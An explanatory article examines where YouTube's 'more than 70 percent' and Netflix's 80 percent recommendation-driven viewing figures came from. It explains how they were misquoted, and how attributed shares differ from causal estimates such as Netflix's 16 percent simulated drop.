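# How much YouTube and Netflix viewing comes from recommendation algorithms: the 70% and 80% figures

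## What did YouTube and Netflix say, and when?

YouTube and Netflix have both given figures for how much viewing their recommendation algorithms account for. YouTube's figure, 70 percent, is best known from a January 2018 panel at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, where Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, spoke. CNET, in *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018), reported that Mohan said AI-driven recommendations lure viewers in for "more than 70 percent of the time you spend watching". Netflix's figure, 80 percent, comes from a journal article by two of its staff. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote that the company's system "in total influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed at Netflix".

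Neither company published the method behind its number. Both numbers appear to be attributed shares, meaning the fraction of viewing time that a service credits to its recommendations based on where the viewer started playing the video. An attributed share differs from the incremental effect of recommendations, which is the viewing that would not have happened under some stated alternative, such as showing everybody the most popular titles. If someone opens Netflix to watch a particular film and spots it on the homepage before searching, the time spent watching it counts toward the attributed share but probably not toward the incremental effect.

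### Recommender systems and watch time

A recommender system is the set of algorithms that choose and order videos for a user who has not asked for a specific one. Recommendation surfaces are the places in a product where those videos appear. YouTube has two main ones, according to the company's explanation, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The homepage, which users see when they first open YouTube, mixes personal recommendations with videos from subscriptions and recent news. The "Up Next" panel appears beside a playing video and suggests what to watch next.

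When YouTube began building the system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and collected them on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites. The later system compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, so a tennis fan may see jazz on the homepage if other fans of the same tennis videos also watch jazz. According to a summary of a September 2026 interview by PPC Land, a marketing news site, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, Todd Beaupré, said the system creates a new ranking for each viewer when that person opens the app, using watch history, time of day, device and other information.

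Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described a Netflix homepage of about 40 rows, each with up to 75 videos, and different algorithms for different kinds of row. One algorithm ranks the whole catalogue for each member and supplies the genre rows, which is why two people looking at "Suspenseful Movies" often see entirely different films. Another finds similar titles for the rows headed "Because You Watched". A third handles Continue Watching, the row of titles a member has already started, by estimating whether the person means to resume or has given up. A further algorithm decides which rows to show and in what order. Netflix had a practical reason for this work, because its research suggested that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. On its help pages, Netflix says the system's inputs include time of day, device and length of viewing, but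 not age or gender. It also says members can always search the catalogue instead.

Both companies' percentages are shares of time. YouTube calls the total time its users spend playing video "watch time", and Netflix calls it "hours streamed". Counting plays can give a very different result. If somebody watches three one-minute clips found through search and then a 27-minute video from the homepage, recommendations account for 25 percent of the views and 90 percent of the watch time. When YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. The definition of a view has also changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is changing how it counts views*, reported that YouTube would soon count a view in every format from the moment a video starts playing, and PPC Land dates the change to 24 August 2026. Any share of views that YouTube published now would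 be hard to compare with an older one, whereas watch time does not depend on how views are counted.

### YouTube: "more than 70 percent"

The technology site The Verge published the figure in August 2017, five months before Mohan's panel. For an article on YouTube's recommendations, its reporter interviewed Beaupré, then a group product manager, and Jim McFadden, the technical lead for recommendations. The reporter wrote that more than 70 percent of the time people spent watching YouTube now came from algorithmic recommendations. The figure presumably came from YouTube, but the reporter did not quote or name a source for it in that sentence.

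The reporter presented the 70 percent figure as a result of YouTube's adoption, from 2015, of techniques from Google Brain, its parent company's AI research division. The reporter added in the same paragraph that YouTube was recommending 200 million different videos a day and that the time people spent on videos from the homepage had grown twentyfold in three years. The article gives no earlier value for the 70 percent, so a reader cannot tell how much of it was new. The blog kottke.org repeated the claim that month under a headline that begins *More than 70% of the time people spend watching videos on YouTube* and credits "AI recommendations", where The Verge had written "algorithmic".

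Mohan spoke on Wednesday 10 January 2018. CNET published its report at 10:05 that morning, Pacific time, and corrected it five hours later. In the correction note, CNET said it had misstated the portion of viewing hours that came from recommendations, and added, "It's more than 70 percent." The note omits the wrong number, but it survives in CBS News (2018), *CES: YouTube's AI is the puppetmaster over what you watch*, which has nearly the same text with "more than 75 percent" and no correction. CBS most likely took the story before CNET fixed it. The figure to use is therefore 70 percent, which The Verge's article supports independently of the CES reports. Later writers who give 75 percent for YouTube probably got it from the uncorrected story, though some may have confused YouTube with Netflix, which had used a 75 percent figure of its own.

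CNET only paraphrased Mohan on the 70 percent figure, and the word "lured" is CNET's. It quoted him directly on mobile viewing sessions, which he said lasted more than 60 minutes on average "because of what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you", and on YouTube's aim of giving each viewer something like a personal channel.

Retellings began to change the claim within a day. On 11 January, Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) dropped the "more than" and added a contrast with "user search" that CNET had not attached to the statistic. A reader could conclude that search made up the other 30 percent, although YouTube viewing also starts from subscriptions and from links on other sites. Cheddar, a business news channel that interviewed Mohan at about the same time, reported that AI now drove "70 percent of its viewed content",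 whereas people had used early YouTube as a search engine. "Viewed content" could mean videos, views or hours. Hours is the safest reading, because CNET's correction refers to viewing hours and The Verge also wrote about time.

By 2021, YouTube no longer gave a percentage. In its explanation of the recommendation system that year, it wrote that recommendations drive "a significant amount of the overall viewership", "even more than channel subscriptions or search". This claim is much weaker than the 70 percent figure, because it would also be true if recommendations brought in 40 percent of viewing, search 30, subscriptions 20 and outside links the remaining 10.

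YouTube did include other statistics in that post. It disclosed that watch time had risen by 0.5 percent over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid videos. The post also contains a 70 percent figure that could be mistaken for the old one. This figure is the fall in US watch time on recommended "borderline" videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to, after YouTube started demoting such videos in 2019. (Borderline videos come close to breaking YouTube's rules.) YouTube may have left out the overall share because much of the post answers the charge that recommendations spread misinformation and push people toward extreme material, and a large share would have been awkward to repeat there. This is a guess, since YouTube gave no reason for the omission.

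YouTube appears not to have published a newer percentage. Beaupré gave a 39-minute interview in September 2026, nearly all of it about recommendations, but PPC Land's detailed account of it includes no share of watch time. Beaupré came closest by saying that people watch videos from the channels they subscribe to more often through the suggested list beside a playing video than anywhere else on YouTube.

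### Netflix: 60, 75 and 80 percent

Netflix was already making such claims when it rented DVDs by post. In *Theses on Netflix*, a blog post of 24 November 2008, Slee (2008) cited a company claim that Cinematch, its recommender system at the time, drove 60 percent of rentals. Slee valued those rentals at more than half a billion dollars for the year. The journalist Clive Thompson wrote about Cinematch in the New York Times Magazine that same month, when Netflix was offering a million dollars to anyone who could improve the system's predictions by 10 percent. Discussing the article on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Thompson put the share at "almost two thirds" of the films people rented, which may be the 60 percent figure rounded up. He also said that customers picked these films because the computer had recommended them, but neither Thompson on the radio nor Slee offered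 evidence that Netflix had tested this causal claim.

In April 2012, as the business was moving to streaming, the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico raised the figure on the company's technology blog, writing that "now 75% of what people watch is from some sort of recommendation". Within days, 24/7 Wall St., in *Netflix Recommendations Getting More Personal (NFLX)* (2012), and The Next Web (2012) reproduced the sentence in identical words. According to the longer extract in 24/7 Wall St., people who rented DVDs chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day, and Netflix learned nothing while they watched. People who stream can sample a few videos before settling on one, and Netflix can see whether they finish it. The engineers had adapted their algorithms to these changes and cited the 75 percent as evidence of success.

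However, "what people watch" could refer to titles, plays or hours, and "some sort of recommendation" is just as vague. The figure was still in use sixteen months later. ETCentric's *Netflix Viewing Activity Is Largely Recommendation Driven* (2013), drawing on a report in Wired, gave Netflix's estimate as 75 percent of "viewing activity", which also doesn't specify the unit.

When Netflix published the 80 percent figure in December 2015, it finally specified that it was measuring hours. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt mentioned in passing, at the start of a passage about search, that the recommender system is used on most screens of the product and influences choice for about 80 percent of hours streamed, with the other 20 percent coming from search. Elsewhere in the article, they reported that members discover two of every three streamed hours on the homepage. Netflix was then streaming more than 100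 million hours a day to over 65 million members, so the claim covered at least 80 million hours a day. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt didn't say what period they measured or how they determined that a recommendation had influenced a choice. They were far more exact about their experiments, explaining for example that in one typical case a test needs roughly two million members in each group to detect a 0.1 percentage point difference in the share who keep their subscription.

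The 60, 75 and 80 percent figures can't safely be read as a rising trend because their units differ. The first is a share of DVD rentals, and the last is a share of hours. Counting titles and counting hours give very different results at Netflix, since a film lasts one evening and a long series may have 60 hour-long episodes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt themselves warned that simply counting hours gives far too much credit to series with many seasons. If members tended to find their series on the homepage and searched mainly for films, switching from titles to hours would have raised the percentage even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

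### Later uses of the 80 percent

Writers who repeated the Netflix figure soon changed it from a share of hours watched to a share of subscribers. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, interviewed Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product innovation, when the service had about 104 million subscribers. It reported him as saying that approximately 80 percent of subscribers "trust and follow the recommendations of the algorithm". The two shares can easily differ. If every subscriber spent 80 percent of their viewing time on recommended titles and found the rest by searching, recommendations would account for 80 percent of hours, but 100 percent of subscribers would follow them. MobileSyrup was paraphrasing Yellin, so either he or the reporter could have made the error.

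PyImageSearch, a programming tutorial site, merged the 2012 and 2015 figures into one range, stating that "now 75-80% of what people watch is from some recommendation". The wording, including the "now", is almost the same as Amatriain and Basilico's.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees during the project, wrote in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (November 2026) that the recommender system "drives approximately 80% of the 97 billion hours of viewership" in the first half of that year. MediaPost had reported the 97 billion total in July, as an increase of 2 percent, in *Netflix Viewing Hours Hit 97B, Q2 Revenue +13%* (2026). But Aridor and colleagues cite Gomez-Uribe and Hunt for the 80 percent, so the implied 78 billion hours is a 2026 total multiplied by a 2015 share.

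Between the two papers, Netflix viewing grew about fivefold, from a little over 100 million hours a day to about 536 million. An article from 2015 cannot show whether recommendations kept the same share of that viewing. The wording also became stronger. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the system "influences choice"; in the 2026 paper it "drives" viewing, and a few pages later the hours are "sourced from the recommendations".

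Aridor and colleagues evidently had the data for a new estimate, at least for the users they studied. Their paper reports a holdback test, which keeps some users on an older version of a system and compares them with users who get the updates. As part of the test, they sorted the first play of each session by whether it came from a recommendation, a search, a title already under way or a saved list. They reported that the recommended share was 0.5 percent higher, in relative terms, among users with the newer algorithms, but they did not publish the share itself. Since 2015, Netflix appears to have released no other estimate of the share of viewing hours that comes from recommendations.

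## What counts as viewing driven by recommendations?

An attributed share is a simple fraction:

attributed share = hours credited to the recommender system ÷ all hours watched

A service can read the total hours watched from its logs. To work out how many of those hours to credit to recommendations, it first has to decide which plays count as recommended, and the result depends heavily on that decision. Suppose a service's users watch 100 hours of video. They find 10 hours through search and 10 through links on other sites. They spend 30 hours resuming titles, 20 on videos they pick on the homepage from channels they subscribe to, and 20 on other recommended videos. The last 10 hours come from autoplay, which starts another video when one ends.

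| What the service credits to its recommender system | Hours credited | Attributed share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except search and outside links | 80 | 80% |
| The same, minus resumed titles | 50 | 50% |
| Minus subscribed channels as well | 30 | 30% |
| Minus autoplay as well | 20 | 20% |

People watched the same things in all four cases. The service could also leave resumed titles out of the total, on the grounds that viewers weren't choosing anything new. That would raise the share from 50 percent to 71 percent (50 of 70 hours).

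### Netflix: resumed episodes

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt attributed 80 percent of Netflix viewing hours to the recommender system and 20 percent to search, with no separate category for hours when a member opens Netflix and resumes a series. Most of those hours probably fall into the 80 percent, because the Continue Watching algorithm is part of the recommender system and people rarely need to search for a series they are halfway through. Netflix has not published how many of its hours are resumed viewing, but the number could be large on a service with so many long series.

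The share also depends on whether Netflix credits the place where a member first found a series or the place where each viewing session began. Suppose a member searches for a series of ten one-hour episodes, watches the first, and watches the rest on nine later evenings from the Continue Watching row. Under the first rule, all ten hours go to search, while under the second, one hour goes to search and nine go to the recommender system. If the member had first found the series on the homepage, both rules would give the recommender system all ten hours. Crediting by session therefore tends to produce a higher share for recommendations.

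Another figure in the 2015 article suggests that Netflix may have attributed viewing to the place where a member first found the title. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that members "discovered" two of every three hours on the homepage, and that Netflix's data include where each discovery happened. If the 80 percent follows the same rule, recommendations on other screens account for the difference, about 13 percent of hours. But they described the 80 percent with the phrase "influences choice", which may be a looser standard. If it is, subtracting one figure from the other is not valid.

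Even the distinction between recommendations and search is unclear. The Popular row on Netflix's homepage relies heavily on what everybody is watching, so a play from it can count as recommended although personal taste had little to do with it. Members also often search for titles that Netflix doesn't carry, and the service suggests alternatives. Somebody who plays one of these has followed a recommendation, but the hours presumably count toward the 20 percent for search.

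Netflix's more recent research defines recommendations more narrowly. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) wrote that they "do not consider" the Continue Watching row a recommendation. In their 2026 paper, Aridor and colleagues also kept continued titles separate and defined recommendations as titles on the homepage. The 80 percent figure from 2015 covers most of Netflix's screens, so when Aridor and colleagues apply it to viewing in 2026, they are using a share based on a broader definition than the one in their own experiment.

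Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes. The recent papers study how the choice of algorithm changes what people play, and somebody in the middle of a series will probably finish it whichever algorithm Netflix uses. The 2015 article describes everything the recommender system does, including the convenience of putting the right half-watched series at the front of the row. Because the 80 percent includes these series, it is higher than the share of viewing in which Netflix suggested something new.

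### YouTube: the cases without a rule

YouTube has published even less than Netflix about what it counts as driven by recommendations. It has not said what makes up the other 30 percent of viewing, so readers can't tell what the 70 percent figure excludes. At least five kinds of viewing could be counted or left out.

Videos from subscribed channels are probably the most important ambiguous case, because the homepage mixes them with other recommendations. YouTube's 2021 post treated recommendations and subscriptions as separate sources of viewing, but it also referred to "non-subscribed" recommendations, a category that makes sense only if other recommended videos come from subscribed channels. A subscriber who clicks on a favourite channel's new video on the homepage could therefore be counted under either recommendations or subscriptions. The overlap may be large, since Beaupré said in 2026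 that viewers reach subscribed channels most often through the suggested list. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) called the channels people follow "a key source of recommendations" and complained that nobody had properly examined the implications of the "non-subscribed" category.

Viewing through the "Up Next" panel can be counted by video or by visit. Suppose someone follows a link from a news site to a YouTube video and then clicks on three more in the panel. Recommendations account for three of the four videos if each is counted separately, but for none if YouTube credits the whole visit to the way it began. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) found that 80 percent of visits in a large panel of American desktop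 users consisted of a single video, and both methods give the same result for those visits. But those visits contained only about a third of all the videos watched, so the choice of method could matter a good deal for the rest.

Autoplay makes it harder to decide which viewing counts as driven by recommendations. When a video ends, YouTube can start the first one in "Up Next" without a click. The algorithm chose that video, but the viewer may have left the room. Autoplay also runs through playlists, where a person chose the videos.

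The first video somebody reaches through a link on another site is clearly not YouTube's recommendation. Many people also watch YouTube videos in players embedded on other sites, and neither The Verge nor CNET reported whether the total viewing time behind the 70 percent figure includes those hours. Leaving them out would raise the share attributed to recommendations.

YouTube added Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, after Mohan gave the figure in 2018. The recommender system picks each Short as viewers swipe, so a broad rule would count nearly all viewing in the feed as driven by recommendations. EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* cites a 2026 study by Metricool, a company that sells social media software, in which 61 percent of all unpaid views came from the Shorts feed, 11 percent from subscribers and 9 percent from YouTube search. The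 feed's share of watch time must be much smaller, because Shorts are so brief. Metricool's customers are also mostly brands and creators, whose videos may not be typical of what people watch. Still, Shorts have probably changed where views come from enough that a share from 2018 would no longer hold, even under the same rule.

### Independent counts of how viewers reach YouTube videos

Counts by researchers outside YouTube depend on the unit as much as the company's do. Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010) collected data from YouTube's public pages and found that search was the largest source of views overall, but that for most videos the largest source was the list of related videos. Both can be true because a small number of hits receive a large share of all views. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022) cites the finding about most videos alongside the 70 percent figure, as evidence that recommendations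 are the main route to information online, but omits the finding that search led in total views.

*YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation* (2011) quotes Google's engineers as saying that recommendations made up about 60 percent of video clicks from the homepage. This figure covers only one page and counts clicks, so it can't be used as an early value of the 70 percent. The engineers also treated lists such as "Most Viewed" as separate from recommendations and compared the two, whereas Netflix five years later counted its Popular row as part of its recommender system.

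A later study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed individual viewers, using browsing records that the ratings company Nielsen collected from 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. The records covered 21.4 million YouTube video plays on desktop computers. The researchers looked at the page each person visited just before a video, but published the breakdown only for news and political channels, which made up about 3 percent of watch time. Depending on the channels' political leaning, 28 to 40 percent of plays followed another YouTube video and 7 to 12 percent followed the YouTube homepage. If all of these count as recommendations, the total is between 37 and 51 percent. Another 6 to 14 percent of plays followed a search, on YouTube or an outside search engine, and 34 to 48 percent followed a page on any other website.

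Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of videos with a smaller sample. They recruited 1,181 American adults, who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020 and kept it for a median of 133 days. Ordinary channels, those outside the study's news and political categories, accounted for about 93 percent of the videos people watched. For these channels, 41.1 percent of views came directly after a page outside YouTube. Recommendations must have supplied less than the remaining 59 percent, which also includes views from YouTube search and channel pages.

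Lall, Agarwal and Sivakumar, in *A YouTube Dataset with User-level Usage Data*, paid 243 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to upload their YouTube watch histories, which contained 1.8 million videos over a year and a half. A watch history lists what somebody watched and when, but not how they found it, so the researchers fetched YouTube's list of related videos for each video and checked whether the next one the person watched was on it. On average, this was true of 21.4 percent of videos, with a range of 3.2 to 47.7 percent across users. Removing videos from subscribed channels would lower the average only to about 20 percent.

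When the researchers counted videos related to anything the person had watched before, not just to the previous video, the share rose from 21.4 to 59.1 percent. For ten of the users, they also replayed a year of viewing in a new account and recorded what YouTube recommended. Of the videos those users went on to watch, 67 percent had already appeared as recommendations. This is close to YouTube's 70 percent only by coincidence, since a viewer can still find a video through search after it has appeared in a list of recommendations. The stricter 21.4 percent figure includes videos that people found some other way, and misses those they picked from the homepage that weren't on the related list.

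None of these studies can confirm or refute the 70 percent figure, mainly because they count videos and YouTube's figure is a share of time. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* gives the figure as around 70 percent of "total views". If YouTube had said that, the 41.1 percent of views that came from outside pages would come close to refuting it, at least for people using a desktop browser. But if people who arrive from another site watched for three minutes on average and everyone else for eight, viewing that starts within YouTube would make up 59 percent of views and 79 percent of watch time. Recommendations could then still account for 70 percent of watch time.

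Shares of watch time also depend on a few very heavy viewers, and small panels contain hardly any of them. The median participant in the study by Chen and colleagues watched YouTube for 0.2 hours a week. The most devoted viewers of one group of political channels, 1.7 percent of the sample, watched a median of 29 hours. A viewer who watches 29 hours adds as much watch time as 145 median participants, so adding or losing a handful of such viewers could noticeably change the result.

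Both browser studies also leave out viewing on phones and televisions. The measurement firm Digital i estimated that, across 20 countries, televisions accounted for 35 percent of YouTube viewing time by the end of 2025 and mobile devices for 31 percent (Sharecast News, 2026), leaving about a third for computers and everything else. The shares were different when the researchers collected their data, but even then, Hosseinmardi and colleagues noted, 40 percent of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube each month, compared with 20 percent in the desktop panel. People seldom follow a link from an email or a news article on a television, so recommendations probably account for more of the viewing there than on computers. The desktop studies may also undercount recommendations on computers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warned that when a video starts by itself in a background tab while someone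 reads another site, their method can record that site as the source of the view.

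## How much viewing would be lost without the recommendations?

The incremental effect of recommendations, like the attributed share, is a fraction of current viewing:

incremental effect = (viewing now − viewing under the alternative) ÷ viewing now

How much viewing would be lost depends on what replaces the recommendations. Suppose a service's users now watch 100 hours. They might watch 60 if the homepage had only a search box, 85 if it showed everyone the same popular titles, and 95 if it used the algorithm from ten years ago. The loss would be 40, 15 or 5 percent, so readers can't interpret an estimate without knowing what the replacement was.

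A good recommender system predicts what people want to watch, so a service that counts where plays begin will credit it with many plays that would have happened anyway. As predictions improve, more of these plays start on the homepage, which raises the share attributed to recommendations without adding any viewing. Even a recommendation that introduces someone to an unfamiliar film may not increase total viewing, if that person would otherwise have spent the evening watching another film on the same service.

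### Amazon: clicks that would have happened anyway

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) is an early measurement of this problem in online shopping. It gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper probably wanted winter clothes in general and might have searched for a hat anyway. The paper calls this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which would not have happened without the recommendation.

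The researchers could not switch Amazon's recommendations off, so they looked for products whose traffic jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 visitors click on a recommended book. Then a popular website links to the page, and it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. If interest in the recommended book hasn't changed, the 500 extra visits caused the 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3 percent. At that rate, the recommendation causes only 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day.

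The visit counts in this example are invented, but the 3 percent rate and the resulting share of one quarter match the study's estimates. Sharma and colleagues used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people and found more than 4,000 suitable jumps in traffic. They concluded that at least 75 percent of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Recommendations accounted for about 30 percent of visits to Amazon's product pages, so by this estimate the recommendations caused about 8 percent of visits. The researchers compared this with an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users for one month in 2012. In that experiment, recommendations increased page views per user by 5 to 9 percent.

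The 8 percent is a rough extrapolation. The researchers measured only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon does not tailor to the individual, and their sample contained too many popular products and ebooks. The 75 percent does not apply to video, because people often open Netflix without having chosen anything, while many Amazon shoppers already have a product in mind.

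### Netflix: a model of what members would play

The most detailed estimate for a video service comes from Netflix's own researchers. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Zielnicki and colleagues treat each day as a single choice, in which a member plays one of about 7,000 titles or plays nothing. Every title gets a score with two main parts. One is how well the title fits the member's tastes, which the model infers from what the member has already watched. The other is a bonus if Netflix is recommending the title to that member, and its size depends on how prominent the title is on the homepage. The scores determine the probabilities:

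chance of playing a title = exp(its score) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(score) over all titles)

The 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix. Suppose exp(score) is 3 for a recommended thriller and adds up to 6 for all other titles. The member then has a 3/10, or 30 percent, chance of playing the thriller and a 9/10, or 90 percent, chance of playing something. If Netflix stops recommending the thriller and its exp(score) drops to 1, the chance of playing it falls to 1/8, or 12.5 percent. But the chance of playing something falls only to 7/8, or 87.5 percent, because most of the thriller's lost plays go to other titles.

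The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers and would play more of them anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random variation that the recommender system adds to some of its choices in order to learn. Their model controls for the information the system has about each member and title, and treats the remaining differences in what members see as random. If the system used information that the model lacks, the estimated bonus would include some of the members' existing tastes and overstate the effect of recommendations.

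The researchers fitted the model to the viewing of about 2 million American members over 35 days in February and March 2025. To check it, they ran a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. In each group, Netflix recommended one category of titles more often, such as unscripted shows, and some other titles less often. The researchers measured which titles gained the plays that others lost, and how many members watched nothing instead. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with these results and accounted for 73 percent of their variation. This is good evidence that the model handles modest changes, but the experiment altered recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, which is much less than replacing all of them.

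The researchers then simulated three replacements for the current system. Each shows members the same number of recommendations as now and leaves the Continue Watching row unchanged. The last column of the table gives a standard index of concentration, which rises when viewing is spread over fewer titles.

| What Netflix would recommend instead | Chance that a member plays anything on a given day | Concentration of viewing |
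|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles picked by matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

These are relative changes, so a member who now watches on 50 days out of 100 would watch on 42 with random recommendations. Matrix factorization is the older method that Netflix described in 2015. It starts from a table of members and titles that is mostly empty, because nobody has watched more than a small part of the catalogue. It gives each member and each title a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a member's list with a title's list reproduces the known entries. Combining the lists in the same way then predicts the missing entries. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version rather than a system Netflix had run, so the 4 percent may overstate how much the recommendations improved over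 a decade.

They also asked why members who are recommended a title play it so much more often than the average member would without a recommendation. They attributed 51.3 percent of the gap to selection, meaning that these members were already more likely to play the title. Another 41.9 percent came from targeting, because a recommendation has a stronger effect on the members Netflix picks than it would on average members. The remaining 6.8 percent came from exposure, the effect of showing the title to an average member. Exposure roughly triples that member's chance of playing the title, but the chance is tiny to begin with.

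About half of the gap, then, consists of plays that would have happened without the recommendation. This split applies to one title at a time. When a title loses its recommendation, many of its plays go to other titles, as in the thriller example, so the split doesn't mean that recommendations cause half of all Netflix viewing.

### How far to trust the 16 percent

The 16 percent is a fall in the chance that a member plays anything on a given day, not a fall in hours watched. A day with one episode counts the same as a day with six. Hours would fall by more than 16 percent if poor recommendations also made members give up after one episode, and by less if the lost days were mostly ones on which members would have watched very little.

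All three alternatives still recommend something. Even the random version fills the homepage with titles, and the model gives each of them the bonus for appearing there. Nobody has published an estimate of what would happen if Netflix removed the rows of recommendations and left only search and the series that members had already started.

Zielnicki and colleagues say their figures are probably lower bounds. They estimated the bonus while members were getting good recommendations and had reason to trust them, and members who kept seeing random titles would presumably learn to ignore the homepage. The data also cover only 35 days, which is too short to measure how many members would eventually cancel. But people might make up for some of the lost recommendations by searching more. Sharma and colleagues expected Amazon's customers to do this if the whole site stopped recommending, so they considered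 their own estimate an upper bound. Netflix members might do the same, though typing a title with a television remote is slow. We don't know which of these reactions would be stronger, so it seems safer to treat 16 percent as a central estimate than as a minimum.

Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's data.

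### Why 80 percent and 16 percent can both be true

The 80 percent from 2015 is an attributed share and the 16 percent is an incremental effect, so they don't conflict. Suppose that Netflix members watch 100 hours, and that Netflix switches to random recommendations:

| Where the viewing starts | Hours now | Hours with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 80 | 50 |
| Search | 20 | 34 |
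| Total | 100 | 84 |

Before the switch to random recommendations, 80 of every 100 hours watched are attributed to recommendations. After it, members watch 30 fewer hours from recommendations but make up 14 of them through search, so total viewing falls by 16 percent. Recommendations still account for 50 of the remaining 84 hours, or about 60 percent, even though Netflix is choosing the titles at random. This could easily happen if the count includes series that members resume from the homepage. A high attributed share is therefore poor evidence that a recommender system works well.

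Dividing 16 by 80 would make one in five recommended hours incremental, but this is only an illustration because the two figures measure different things. The 80 percent is a share of viewing hours, dates from 2015 or earlier, and probably includes Continue Watching. The 16 percent refers to days with a play in the United States in 2025, and the simulation left Continue Watching unchanged. Even with matching data, the division would assume that all the lost viewing had come from recommendations. If bad recommendations drove members to cancel, Netflix would also lose the hours they spent on titles found through search, so the incremental effect could be larger than the share attributed to recommendations.

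### The 2025 holdback test

Netflix has also directly measured how recommendations affect viewing hours, though for a much smaller change. In the holdback test that Aridor and colleagues reported, Netflix withheld updates to its recommendation system from one group of subscribers. The test covered 8,559,252 subscribers and ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. The updates, which the researchers describe as routine, included changes to how the system weighs plays and thumbs-up ratings, and new ranking models for particular parts of the product.

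Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37 percent more hours. They played 0.62 percent more titles in total, counting each episode separately, and 1.2 percent more distinct titles. They played something on 0.21 percent more days. If all subscribers responded the same way, the 0.37 percent increase would add about 2 million hours a day at Netflix's 2026 level of viewing.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations because Netflix assigned people at random and counted what they watched. But it measures only what two months of improvements added to a system that was already good. In the experiment, hours rose nearly twice as much as days with a play, which suggests that the 16 percent fall in days could come with a larger fall in hours. But the ratio for such a small improvement may not hold for a drastic change.

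Aridor and colleagues compare the 0.21 percent with the 4 percent that Netflix would lose by returning to matrix factorization, and note that two months of work produced about 5 percent of that difference. At the same pace, ten years of updates would add up to about 13 percent, or three times the simulated figure. Progress may have been unusually fast in early 2025, or the 4 percent may be too low. Novelty could also have inflated the 2025 result. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warned in 2015 that existing members often respond well to a new algorithm because it shows them titles they hadn't noticed, and that such gains can mislead. But the effects in the 2025 test held steady or grew over the 60 days.

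Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix often found changes to its recommendations that made members use one part of the product more, without measurably affecting overall streaming or cancellations. Some of these changes had effects too small to detect, but others would "simply cannibalize streaming from other parts of the product". If members use a better "Because You Watched" row to find ten hours of viewing they would otherwise have found through search, the share attributed to recommendations goes up but total viewing stays the same.

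### The $1 billion estimate

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also wrote that they thought personalization and recommendations together "save us more than $1B per year". They reasoned that better recommendations lead fewer members to cancel, so Netflix earns more from each member and has fewer to replace. They said that years of work had reduced the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, but they did not show how they calculated $1 billion from that reduction. Netflix had about 65 million members at the time, so $1 billion was roughly $15 per member per year.

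The estimate is of money, not viewing, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not say what they were comparing the system with. In later Netflix papers, Aridor and colleagues and Zielnicki and colleagues both describe the $1 billion as the value in 2015 of using matrix factorization instead of ranking titles by popularity. Zielnicki and colleagues add that, according to internal estimates, going back to matrix factorization now would cost Netflix a similar amount. The comparison with a popularity ranking is plausible, because the 2015 article compares personalized recommendations with popular titles shortly before it gives the figure. But "the combined effect of personalization and recommendations" could equally mean the difference between the full system and no recommendations.

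### YouTube: no comparable experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed or depersonalised YouTube's recommendations and measured the effect on total viewing. It is therefore unknown how much of the 70 percent of viewing attributed to recommendations would be lost without them.

*The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an experiment designed to answer part of this question. It uses a browser extension that replaces some of YouTube's personal recommendations with the generic ones shown to people who aren't logged in. The plan was to assign 500 Americans at random to the altered or the normal version for three months, partly to find out whether personalization increases use of the platform. MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment*, a recruitment page for what seems to be the same study, says the extension records which recommendations people click on and when.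 Neither source gives results. The extension works only in desktop browsers, so it would miss viewing on phones and televisions. It also replaces only some of the recommendations, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of removing personalization altogether.

YouTube tested a more varied set of homepage recommendations for over four months, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over time. Like Netflix's holdback test, this experiment compared two versions of a recommender system.

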